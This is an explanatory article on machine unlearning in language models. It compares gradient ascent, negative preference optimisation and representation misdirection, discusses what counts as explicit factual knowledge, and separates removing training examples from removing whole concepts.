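# Unlearning factual knowledge in language models, and how it differs from removing private data, copyrighted text and harmful behaviour

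## What unlearning is and what people want removed

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it loses chosen data, knowledge or behaviour and otherwise stays the same. Researchers who work on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, use the word for several different goals. They may want to remove a fact about the world, a private person's details, a passage from a novel or a habit of abusive language. What a language model learns from its training text is spread over billions of numbers, so researchers cannot delete any of these things the way they would delete a row from a database.

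### How a language model is trained

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that the program combines with its input. Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a passage and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, which gets larger as that probability gets smaller. It then uses gradient descent to change each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After training on trillions of tokens, the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although no line of its code contains that sentence.

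Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and every layer adds something to it. The vector at a given layer is called the token's hidden representation. Each layer's attention heads move information between positions, so a head at "is" can bring in information from "France". Its MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, adding a vector that depends on the one already there. After the last layer, the model converts the representation at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

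A language model uses largely the same weights for every text it handles, so a change that removes one thing can damage another. Every unlearning method has to deal with this problem.

### The word since 2015

Cao and Yang (2015) named the practice in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They gave three reasons to erase individual records. The first was privacy. The European Union's highest court had recently recognised a "right to be forgotten", and by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links to comply. The second was security, since an attacker can add doctored samples to a malware detector's training data. The third was usability. A member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the television show *Jeopardy!*, and the lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he had deleted the search.

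Their method suited the simpler learning algorithms of the time. They rewrote an algorithm so that the model depended on its training data only through a few sums. To forget a record, they subtracted its share from each sum and recomputed the model. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, the subtraction took less than a second, whereas retraining without one bad sample took over a day.

Language model researchers began using the word around 2022. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed removing private text by reversing the training objective on only the passages the model should lose. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) list a 2022 project on toxic text and 2023 projects on gender bias and the Harry Potter books. The Harry Potter project aimed to stop a model from generating Harry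 Potter content, whether the model had learned it from the novels, blog posts or news articles, so by then the word covered much more than deleting records. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, then applied unlearning to expertise that could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, object that "unlearning" now covers two problems. They propose "untraining" as the name for the older problem of removing the effect of training on particular examples. They would keep "unlearning" for removing a whole subject or behaviour of which the examples are only samples.

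### Four things people ask to have removed

In an ordinary case, a company that has changed its chief executive might want a model trained the year before to stop naming the old one. The outdated statement counts as explicit factual knowledge if the model can give it in answer to differently worded questions, such as who runs the company or what job that person holds.

For private data, *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a social security number that a model memorised in training and might output. Its example for copyright is a model that generates text from the Harry Potter novels. The problem in the copyright case is the wording itself. A model displays verbatim memorisation when it continues a page of the novel word for word after a user types the opening, but not when it merely names the school Harry attends.

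Harmful behaviour is harder to specify. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) studies toxicity, the tendency to generate abusive or harmful language. For instance, a company's chatbot might answer a customer's irritated complaint with an insult. The model stores no instruction to insult customers that it could recite when asked, so the behaviour counts as implicit.

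The four requests overlap. Liu and colleagues show how a small open model, Zephyr-7B-beta, answered when asked for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi on a given date. Before unlearning, the model named her as Hina Ameen. Afterwards it answered that the name was not mentioned. Researchers had invented the author for the experiment, but if she were real, the lost statement would be both a fact and a piece of personal data. "Fact" describes the form of what the model loses, while privacy is a reason for removing it. Hazardous knowledge, meaning factual or procedural knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, is also defined by the reason for removing it. Li and colleagues want a model that can no longer explain how to synthesise anthrax but can still explain how to culture yeast, although both are matters of laboratory fact and differ only in their possible use.

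### The set-up, and why developers do not simply retrain

Descriptions of unlearning use a few common terms. The original model is the model before unlearning. The forget set contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set contains the examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. In principle the retain set is all the rest of the training data, but researchers often use a substitute, such as a collection of Wikipedia articles. The retrained reference is the model that the same training procedure would have produced from scratch without the forget set. An unlearning method is meant to make the original model behave like the retrained reference, using a small fraction of the compute that retraining would take.

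Training a large language model is slow and expensive, and removal requests arrive over time. According to Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*, Google had received more than a quarter of a million requests to remove search links by July 2015, which works out at several hundred a day. Even a few such requests about a language model would make it impractical to retrain in full for each one. Cao and Yang's sums don't help either, because a neural network has no such short summary of its training data, since each update starts from weights that all the earlier examples have already shaped.

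Developers who plan ahead can partly avoid this problem. They can divide the training data into portions, save copies of the model during training, and restart from a copy that was never trained on the unwanted data. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that this doesn't help with a model that has already finished training, and that outside auditors usually cannot retrain at all because developers don't share their datasets.

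Some requests come without a forget set to leave out of retraining. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a fact or a capability may come from records nobody has identified, and that a convenient forget set can miss some of the documents the model learned it from. The retrained reference is therefore mostly an ideal for large models, though researchers do build it in small experiments. Zhang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model that had been given extra training on the biographies of 200 fictitious authors, and their "retraining" repeated only that short extra stage with some of the authors left out.

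### Three standard methods

Most methods continue training the original model with a new loss. One part of the loss is meant to remove what the model learned from the forget set, and another part, with an adjustable weight, preserves performance on the retain set. The methods differ mainly in the first part.

**Gradient ascent** turns ordinary training around. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues its loss is

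$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D_F$ for the forget set, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for the answer or continuation that the model should lose. The model gives $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ after $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. Ordinary training minimises the same quantity with a minus sign in front. Gradient ascent changes the weights so that the model becomes less and less likely to output the forget-set text.

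The loss has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. Cutting a probability from one in ten to one in a hundred lowers the loss by 2.3, and cutting it again to one in a thousand lowers it by another 2.3. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general performance quickly drops to zero and its output turns to gibberish. When they tried to remove two of the 200 authors, the model came closest to the retrained reference at the sixth update and then deteriorated sharply. A developer could stop training at the best point, but they found no discernible pattern in when it comes.

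**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** is their repair. It borrows from direct preference optimisation, a way of training models on pairs of answers in which people have preferred one to the other. Zhang and colleagues treat every forget-set answer as the rejected member of such a pair and leave the preferred member out, which gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

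$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, kept frozen for comparison, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. At any other value the 1 inside the logarithm gives the loss a floor. The update for each example is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}}$$

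At the start the two models agree and $W$ equals 1. With $\beta = 1$, once the probability of the answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, $W$ is about 0.02 and the updates that lower it have almost stopped. NPO thus changes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, but by less on each example as the answer becomes less likely. For the simplified case of logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only to its logarithm under NPO.

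The difference was large on the fictitious authors. When 20 of the 200 authors were to be removed, only NPO combined with a retain loss passed the test of forgetting and also kept the model useful. The test compares statistics of the unlearned model's answers with those of the retrained reference. A pass means that the test detected no difference, which is weaker than showing that the two are the same. When asked about a removed author, the model produced fluent sentences of the usual form with wrong details in them. A user would probably prefer "I don't know", but wrong details are reasonable if the goal is to imitate the retrained reference, since a model that had never been trained on the author might well make something up.

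**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)**, which Li and colleagues devised for hazardous knowledge, leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the hidden representations; *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) draws the same contrast with NPO. Its forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f\sim D_F}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

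The sum runs over the tokens $t$ of a forget-set text $x_f$, which has $L_f$ tokens. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the hidden representation of a token at one chosen layer of the model under training. $\mathbf{u}$ is a vector of length one whose direction Li and colleagues draw at random and then keep fixed, $c$ is a number that stretches it, and the double bars measure distance. The retain loss holds the representations of retain-set texts $x_r$, drawn from the retain set $D_R$ and $L_r$ tokens long, close to those of the frozen original, $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$:

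$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim D_R}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the balance between forgetting and retaining. RMU changes the weights of only three neighbouring layers, so that text on the subject being removed produces a large, meaningless vector that later layers cannot easily process.

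Li and colleagues used biology papers and software documents as forget sets and Wikipedia text as the retain set. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on four-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing yields 25%, fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. Its accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its scores on that test's ordinary virology and computer security questions dropped a great deal. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their method, which changes three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. That would make it suppression, which stops a model from producing knowledge its weights still hold.

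Later work supports the concession. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) counts RMU among the most widely used methods and says it collapses all forget-set representations to a single point, a more drastic change than a model needs to lose the link between a text and its next word. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) nevertheless finds RMU's changes easy to reverse, and attributes this to updates that fall largely along the main directions in which representations vary.

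RMU also transfers poorly from one kind of request to another. Atil and colleagues first tried an RMU-style loss on toxic language, and it cut toxicity by only 2–3%. They then designed a loss for toxicity that acts on several layers at once and, in each layer, pushes against a direction associated with toxicity. This cut toxicity by 6–24%. The trials covered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for larger ones.

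## What counts as explicit factual knowledge

Developers can apply gradient ascent, NPO and RMU to any forget set without defining what a fact is, but they need a definition to check whether the fact was removed. For example, a developer who wants a model to forget the name of a former chief executive has to decide which questions the model should stop answering, and that depends on what counts as knowing the name.

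### Fact triples and the prompt test

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, for example (France, capital, Paris). Databases such as Wikidata store facts in this form, so a program can look up the object directly. A language model has no such entry. The researcher instead writes a sentence that leaves the object out and sees which word the model supplies. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, use a test that amounts to

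$$\hat{o} = \underset{o' \in \mathcal{V}}{\arg\max}\; P(o' \mid s, t_r)$$

Here $t_r$ is a sentence template for the relation, such as "x plays at y position", $\mathcal{V}$ is the model's vocabulary, and $\hat{o}$ is the word the model gives the highest probability. The model counts as knowing the fact if $\hat{o}$ is the correct object.

The result depends on how the template is worded. Jiang and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model that fills gaps in sentences, on who made the software DirectX. Its top answer was Intel after "DirectX is developed by" and Microsoft, which is correct, after "DirectX is created by". A wrong answer to one prompt therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, and the score from any single prompt is only a lower bound on what the model knows. On a benchmark of 41 relations, the same BERT model scored 31.1% with handwritten prompts, 34.1% with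 the best single prompt an automatic search found for each relation, and 39.6% with several prompts combined.

*Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) makes the variety of wordings part of the definition. A model $F$ has mastered the triple if

$$F(q_{s,r}) = o, \qquad q \in \mathbf{Q},\; o \in \mathbf{O}$$

$\mathbf{Q}$ contains all the ways of asking for relation $r$ of subject $s$, and $\mathbf{O}$ all the acceptable ways of writing the object. For the headquarters of Apple, $\mathbf{Q}$ includes "Apple is headquartered in" and "Apple's head office is based in", and $\mathbf{O}$ includes "Cupertino" and "Cupertino, California". Nobody can list all of $\mathbf{Q}$, so the researchers approximated it with 20 templates of different length and structure for each kind of triple. The formula doesn't specify whether the model must succeed with every wording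 or only with some.

A correct answer can also mislead, because a model can give one without knowing the fact. In the benchmark that Jiang and colleagues used, French was the correct answer to more than half of the questions about people's native language. Always giving the most common answer for each relation scored 22.0%. A model may also guess from a name alone, for instance that a man with an Italian-sounding name speaks Italian.

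### Knowledge and memorisation

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein et al., 2025) defines knowledge as the information a model has stored about its training data, "abstracted from the specific form in which it was encountered". By this definition, knowing that Paris is France's capital is different from memorising the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". A model that had only memorised the sentence could finish it, but might be unable to say where the French government sits.

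Their experiment was designed to separate the two. They invented people, each with a birthdate, birthplace, university, major, employer and home city, and generated biographies from sentence templates. For each person, they kept some templates out of training. The training text might include the statement that James Frida Zhu "is a native of Shanghai", and the model would then have to supply "Shanghai" in a new sentence about Zhu's birthplace. None of the six attributes follows from the others, so the model can't work out the answer by reasoning.

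They also dealt with lucky guesses. Suppose a model has learned only how common each birthplace is, and nothing about individuals. The lowest average loss it can reach is the entropy of the distribution,

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of people with birthplace $v$. With 200 equally common birthplaces this would be $\log 200$, or about 5.3. Only a model that has learned something about particular people can go lower. The models in the experiment reached this level quickly, stayed there for a long stretch of training, and only then began to learn who was born where.

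A model can both memorise a sentence and learn the fact in it from the same passage. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, to the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. They tracked the probability the model gave to the key phrase in an exact sentence from the passage, in a paraphrase of that sentence, and in a new sentence that combined several statements from the passage. Each exposure raised all three probabilities, with the largest gain for the exact sentence and the smallest for the combination. When the model saw a reworded passage each time instead of ten identical copies, the gap between the exact sentence and the paraphrase almost disappeared.

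In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) found that a model can memorise a text without learning to answer questions about the facts in it. They trained models on documents about invented events mixed with ordinary web text. When the invented documents made up 5% of the mixture, the models became better at answering questions about the events. At 50% or 100%, the models seemed only to memorise the documents word for word. Plain lists of the facts improved the answers least, and varied documents improved them more. Kirchenbauer and colleagues caution that their models may have learned general features of the invented documents as well as the separate facts in them. They also distinguish stylistic memorisation, in which a model reproduces the formatting or characteristic phrases of its training text with different content.

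### Paraphrase, reversal and inference

If a model stores a fact independently of any particular sentence, it should give the object however a user words the question. One might also expect it to give the subject when the user supplies the object ("Paris is the capital of which country?"), and to use the fact as a step in answering another question ("Which river runs through the capital of France?"). Models do well on paraphrases, less well on reversed questions and often badly on inferences.

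Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They put each question to a model eight times and computed $g(q)$, the share of correct answers among those that were clearly right or wrong. They then separated two conditions for a fact $f$:

$$\text{encodes } f:\;\; \exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\; g(q) > \tau \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\;\; \forall q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > \tau$$

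The threshold $\tau$ was one half. $\mathcal{E}_f$ holds two prompts that begin with the original Wikipedia text up to where the object appears, and success on either shows that the model has stored the fact. $Q_f$ holds four ordinary questions, two asking for the object and two for the subject, and the model must pass all four.

Many facts met the looser condition but not the stricter one. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, among the strongest models in the study, encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed the stricter condition for 26–34% when they had to answer immediately and for 11–12% when they could reason first. Rewording did not explain these failures, since in 104 statistical comparisons Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions close to the Wikipedia text and natural rephrasings. These comparisons average over many facts, so a particular fact may still depend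 on its wording, but the DirectX problem looks less serious in newer models than it was in BERT.

The direction of the question mattered more. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked for the object and 74% when asked for the subject. In the most extreme form of this gap, called the reversal curse, a model trained on "A is B" cannot answer questions that start from B. According to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025), training on "A is B" changes how the model represents A but not how it represents B. If that were the whole explanation, (France, capital, Paris) and (Paris, capital of, France) would be separate facts for the model.

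Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, found evidence that a fact and its reverse are separate facts to a model. They trained a 41-million-parameter model on company records, and learning a record forwards and backwards took up as much capacity as learning two unrelated records. Calderon and colleagues found evidence against this view. When they turned the reversed questions into multiple choice, models did at least about as well as on direct ones, so the link seems to exist in both directions even when a model cannot produce the answer unaided. Calderon and colleagues' result is the better guide to the models people use, because Lu and colleagues tested a tiny model that saw each kind of record in only one wording.

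Failures are worst when a model has to make inferences from a fact. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment on knowledge editing, which overwrites one fact in a model with another. The best method changed the targeted answer 99.7% of the time in Vicuna-7B, but the model then correctly answered only 6.9% of the questions that needed the new fact as an intermediate step. For example, after an edit that made Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, a model should also change its answer about which college Microsoft's founder attended.

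Models fail in the same way on facts they learned in ordinary training, so shallow editing may not be the only cause. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a body of work in which models answer two simple questions correctly but fail the question that combines them. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained small models on synthetic text and found that accuracy on combined questions rose and then declined, even though the models still recalled both facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests inference without requiring models to recall facts from training. Its prompts give the birth years of three people, then match each of three others to one of the first three born in the same year. The model must give the birth year of one of those others. Guessing scores 33.3%. The best models in the study, with 8 billion parameters and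 a trillion tokens of training, scored about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. Models of that size are far weaker than current leading systems, but the experiment shows that a model can fail an inference even when the prompt contains every fact it needs.

Failing an inference is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a fact. Success is also ambiguous, because the model may have memorised the answer to the combined question as a separate fact, as Ye and colleagues point out.

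### What the failures do to the definition

Some philosophical accounts of knowledge require more than any of these tests. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) translate five of them into conditions on language models. Under the strictest, a model knows a true statement only if it also believes everything that follows from the statement and nothing that contradicts it. They tested Llama-3-8B on the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed and correctly added that platypuses have fur. But it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that a platypus is not a mammal. It therefore did not know the statement by this standard. It did know the statement under a more practical account, which requires only that a belief lead to mostly correct predictions on relevant matters. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed about 100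 researchers, and 54% of the philosophers but only 31% of the computer scientists answered that current language models do not know things.

Unlearning doesn't depend on the outcome of that debate, because a developer needs to find out what a model can be made to say, whatever we call it. The paraphrase test is the sensible minimum for this purpose, because it separates a fact from a remembered sentence and models can pass it. Reversal and inference tests then measure how widely the model can use the fact. If a model also had to pass those tests, many statements it readily gives to users would not count as factual knowledge, and a developer could leave them in place.

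False statements can also count as explicit factual knowledge, since a developer may want a model to unlearn a statement because it is out of date. Ye and colleagues give the example of Britain's prime minister, who was Boris Johnson in text collected in 2020 and Rishi Sunak in text from late 2022. A triple without a date can become false even if the model doesn't change.

The strict condition of Calderon and colleagues also makes a poor test of removal. A model stops "knowing" a fact as soon as it fails one of the four questions, so a method that damaged only the reversed questions would seem to have removed a fact that the model still gave to anyone who asked directly. Removal has to defeat the looser condition, so that no prompt brings the fact back:

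$$\forall q \in \mathcal{E}_f \cup Q_f,\;\; g(q) \le g_0(q)$$

where $g_0(q)$ is the score of a model that never learned the fact and can only guess. The threshold of one half is too lenient here as well. If a model gives a private phone number in three of every eight replies, it falls below the threshold, but someone who asks eight times has a 98% chance of seeing the number at least once.

### Two meanings of "implicit"

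Researchers differ on what they contrast with explicit knowledge. In work on toxic language, Atil and colleagues, among others, use "implicit" to mean a tendency rather than a stated fact.

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses "implicit knowledge" in a different sense. Suppose the forget set contains the question "Who is the son of Prince Charles?" with the answer Prince William. Implicit knowledge then covers the same question in other words, the question with "Prince Charles" replaced by "Charles Philip Arthur George", the reversed question about William's father, and a question that needs the fact as a step, such as one asking for the son's birthday. All of these concern facts, and they are implicit only in that the forget set doesn't state them in that form. The benchmark UGBench uses them as its test questions.

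The two meanings of "implicit" can seriously mislead a reader. A method that removes implicit knowledge in Wang and colleagues' sense may do nothing to stop a chatbot from insulting customers. They also count reworded questions as implicit, although under the definition above, answering reworded questions is what makes factual knowledge explicit. Using "implicit" only for behaviour is clearer, as is calling the questions about William's father or birthday "neighbouring questions".

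### What the content is, and why someone wants it gone

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) lists privacy, copyright and safety as the three motives that recur in the unlearning literature. Correcting errors is a fourth, as when a model names a company's former chief executive as the current one. None of these motives determines what kind of thing the model must unlearn. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) gives the same three motives and identifies stopping a model from producing specific factual knowledge as a common goal that can serve any of them.

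The content can take at least four forms: a fact, a word sequence, a procedure or a tendency. Each can occur with any of the reasons, as these invented examples show.

| Form | Privacy | Copyright | Safety | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | A private person's address | What happens in a novel | Which common product contains a dangerous ingredient | A chief executive who has left |
| Word sequence | A private email, word for word | A page of a novel | The code of a computer virus | A press release that the company has withdrawn |
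| Procedure | How to get past one person's security questions | The exercises in a commercial training course | How to grow a dangerous microbe | An outdated first-aid routine |
| Tendency | Volunteering details about people nobody asked about | Writing in the style of a living author | Insulting users | Giving confident answers to questions that have none |

The four usual categories do not correspond to the rows or to the columns. Fact is a form, privacy is a reason, and "copyrighted text" and "harmful behaviour" each combine a reason with a form. A request to remove a dangerous recipe fits none of the four neatly, because the recipe is harmful but is not a behaviour.

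The form of the material to be removed is often a better guide to method than the reason for removing it. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) tried to remove a model's knowledge of the Harry Potter novels. Although the motive is copyright, artificially generated textbook chapters about the novels worked consistently better as a forget set than excerpts from them. That makes sense if the target is a body of facts, because a textbook states facts about the story directly and an excerpt mostly doesn't. Triantafillou and colleagues also group past work by what it removes. They classify the removal of copyrighted sentences and private records as untraining, and the removal of dangerous knowledge and artistic style as unlearning in their narrower sense.

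### Six test cases

The triple (France, capital, Paris) is a fact by every test in this literature. A model can give the answer in many wordings, the relation has a single object, and the reversed question also has a single answer. This makes it a convenient example, but an unusually easy one. The statement that a certain actor was born in London, for instance, reverses to "Who was born in London?", which has thousands of correct answers.

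A private person's phone number can be written as a triple, with the person as subject and the digits as object. Lu and colleagues treat company registration numbers this way, along with the names of companies' legal representatives. But a phone number is arguably just a string, with no meaning to paraphrase and little to infer from it except perhaps a region. If it appeared on only one web page, the model may be able to produce it only when continuing that page's text, which would be verbatim memorisation. Lu and colleagues' experiments can't settle whether such numbers are factual knowledge or memorised text, because they used the same wording for training and testing.

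A phone number can be factual knowledge even though its digits have to be exact, because a user can ask for it in many ways, such as "What is her number?" or "How do I ring her?". If the model gives the number each time, the number counts as factual knowledge. If the number comes out only after the original page's opening words, the model has memorised a passage. The same number may therefore be a fact in one model and a memorised string in another. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) argues that information about private individuals is easier to remove cleanly than information about public figures, because it has fewer connections to other information.

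A novel's plot counts as factual knowledge, and a model can have it without being able to recite a page. A strict reader could deny this because Harry Potter does not exist, but "In the novels, Harry attends Hogwarts" is a true statement about real books. A model can be questioned about it as about any other fact, and both Chang and colleagues and Kirchenbauer and colleagues use invented events to study how models learn facts. A plot is a large set of statements with an order and with causes that connect them, and a list of triples would lose much of that. Calderon and colleagues had a similar difficulty with encyclopaedia text, and worked with whole propositions because many relations were too complex for a triple.

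**A famous line with its author.** That Shakespeare wrote "To be, or not to be" is a fact whose subject is the line. The line itself is harder to classify. It resembles a fact whose object is a piece of text, like the phone number, because a user can ask for it in several ways ("How does Hamlet's best-known speech begin?"). But it is also a word sequence that the model may continue without any question, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues count even short common phrases as verbatim memorisation. Both descriptions are right, and they need different tests. A model that has successfully unlearned the attribution might still complete the line but no longer name its author, while a model that has lost only the ability to recite the line might still recognise it and name Shakespeare.

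The individual steps of a laboratory procedure, described in general terms, count as explicit factual knowledge, but the procedure as a whole is better treated as a separate form of knowledge. To culture yeast, for example, one prepares a nutrient medium, sterilises it, adds the yeast and keeps it warm. Each step can be stated as a fact, and a model can answer questions about it. Philosophers, as Fierro and colleagues note, distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do it, which shows in performance. A chatbot without equipment can only describe the work, so its performance would consist of putting the steps in order, adapting them to the user's equipment and working out what went wrong when nothing grew. A model might answer every question about the steps and still fail at these tasks, or it might lose a few of the facts and reconstruct them from general biology.

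"Many people associate nursing with women" is a true statement about society, and a model that can give it in several wordings knows a fact. A model might instead repeat the stereotype that nurses are women, however the user words the question. That generalisation is false, but the model supplies it in the same way as it supplies the name of a former chief executive, so it would also count as explicit. One objection is that the training text contains many conflicting statements about nurses, so there is no single object for a triple to hold. This objection is strongest when the model's answer changes with the wording, because the model then fails the paraphrase test.

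A model can also deny the generalisation whenever a user asks about it and still write "she" in most of its stories about nurses. The stereotype is then implicit behaviour, because it is a tendency that no question retrieves as a statement. Such tendencies can be mistaken for knowledge. A model that guesses Italian for every Italian-sounding name will often be right, and a prompt test with a single question would count each correct guess as a fact the model knows about that person.

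## Removing training examples and removing knowledge

Suppose a newspaper asks a developer to remove its ten articles about a company from a trained model, and the company asks the developer to stop the model from naming its former chief executive. All ten articles name her, so the developer could use them as the forget set for both requests. But hundreds of other publications reported who ran the company, so a model that has lost only the effect of the ten articles will still name her. That meets the newspaper's request but not the company's.

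### Training, learning and how to reverse them

Triantafillou and colleagues would call the newspaper's request untraining. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for concept removal, which is what the company wants. They base this on a distinction between training, which means adjusting a model until it makes few errors on a finite set of examples, and learning, which means making few errors on new examples of the same kind. Training usually leads to learning, but an overfitted model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones.

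They also assume that training examples differ in how widely they affect the model's behaviour. One example may change only how the model handles that example, while another may change how it handles many others. A third may change almost nothing because the rest of the data contains the same information.

Triantafillou and colleagues observe that the formal definition of unlearning, which grew out of privacy law, covers only reversing the effect of training on the examples in the forget set. Much recent work requires more than that. A developer who wants to remove abusive language can collect samples of it but never every instance, so the removal has to extend beyond the forget set, just as learning extends beyond the training set. They conclude that the same forget set can have two different correct results, and that a method or test designed for one may be wrong for the other.

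Some experimental evidence supports this. In a 2024 study of corrupted training data, Goel and others found that methods designed for untraining failed catastrophically when the forget set held only part of the corrupted data, according to Triantafillou and colleagues. Evaluation with membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training data, has the same problem. If the test no longer detects the ten articles, the developer has some evidence of untraining, but the model may still know everything in them from other sources.

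### The two reference models

Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the forget set, $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure and $\mathcal{U}$ the unlearning method. $\mathcal{A}(D)$ is then the original model and $\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)$ the retrained reference. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give different models. The definition therefore compares probabilities. A method achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-untraining if, for every set $R$ of possible weights,

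$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta$$

$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),S,D)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)\in R]+\delta$$

The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ limits how much more likely any result can be under retraining than under unlearning, or the reverse, and $\delta$ allows a small extra difference. If both are zero, each result is equally likely under either procedure. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, no result can be more than about 10.5% more likely under one than under the other.

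These inequalities do not require the model to fail on the forget set. If the retrained reference model can answer a question about the ten articles, the unlearned model should answer it too.

For concept removal Triantafillou and colleagues offer only a sketch. Let $S^{\text{full}}$ be all the training examples that express the concept, of which the forget set is a sample. The method should then satisfy

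$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),S,D)\;\approx\;\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S^{\text{full}}),\qquad S\subseteq S^{\text{full}}$$

where $\approx$ means that the two sides are statistically indistinguishable, by a measure they leave open. The method gets the same input as before, but the result has to match a model trained without any example of the concept. If the forget set happens to contain every example, untraining and concept removal are the same task.

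### How much a single document matters

Whether untraining changes anything depends on how much the model relied on the forget set. The memorisation score measures this for one training example $i$, with input $x_i$ and correct output $y_i$:

$$\text{mem}(\mathcal{A},D,i)=\Pr_{f\sim\mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim\mathcal{A}(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

The first term is the share of training runs on all the data in which the model $f$ outputs the example's label. The second is the same share when the example is left out of training. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, because a model would hardly ever output "chair" for it without having trained on that example.

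Cross-influence is the same difference, measured on another example $j$:

$$\text{xinf}(\mathcal{A},D,i,j)=\Pr_{f\sim\mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x_j)=y_j]-\Pr_{f\sim\mathcal{A}(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_j)=y_j]$$

If a forget set has little influence on itself or on other examples, untraining leaves the model as it was. If the set strongly influences only itself, the model gets worse only on that set. If it also influences other examples, the model gets worse on those examples too.

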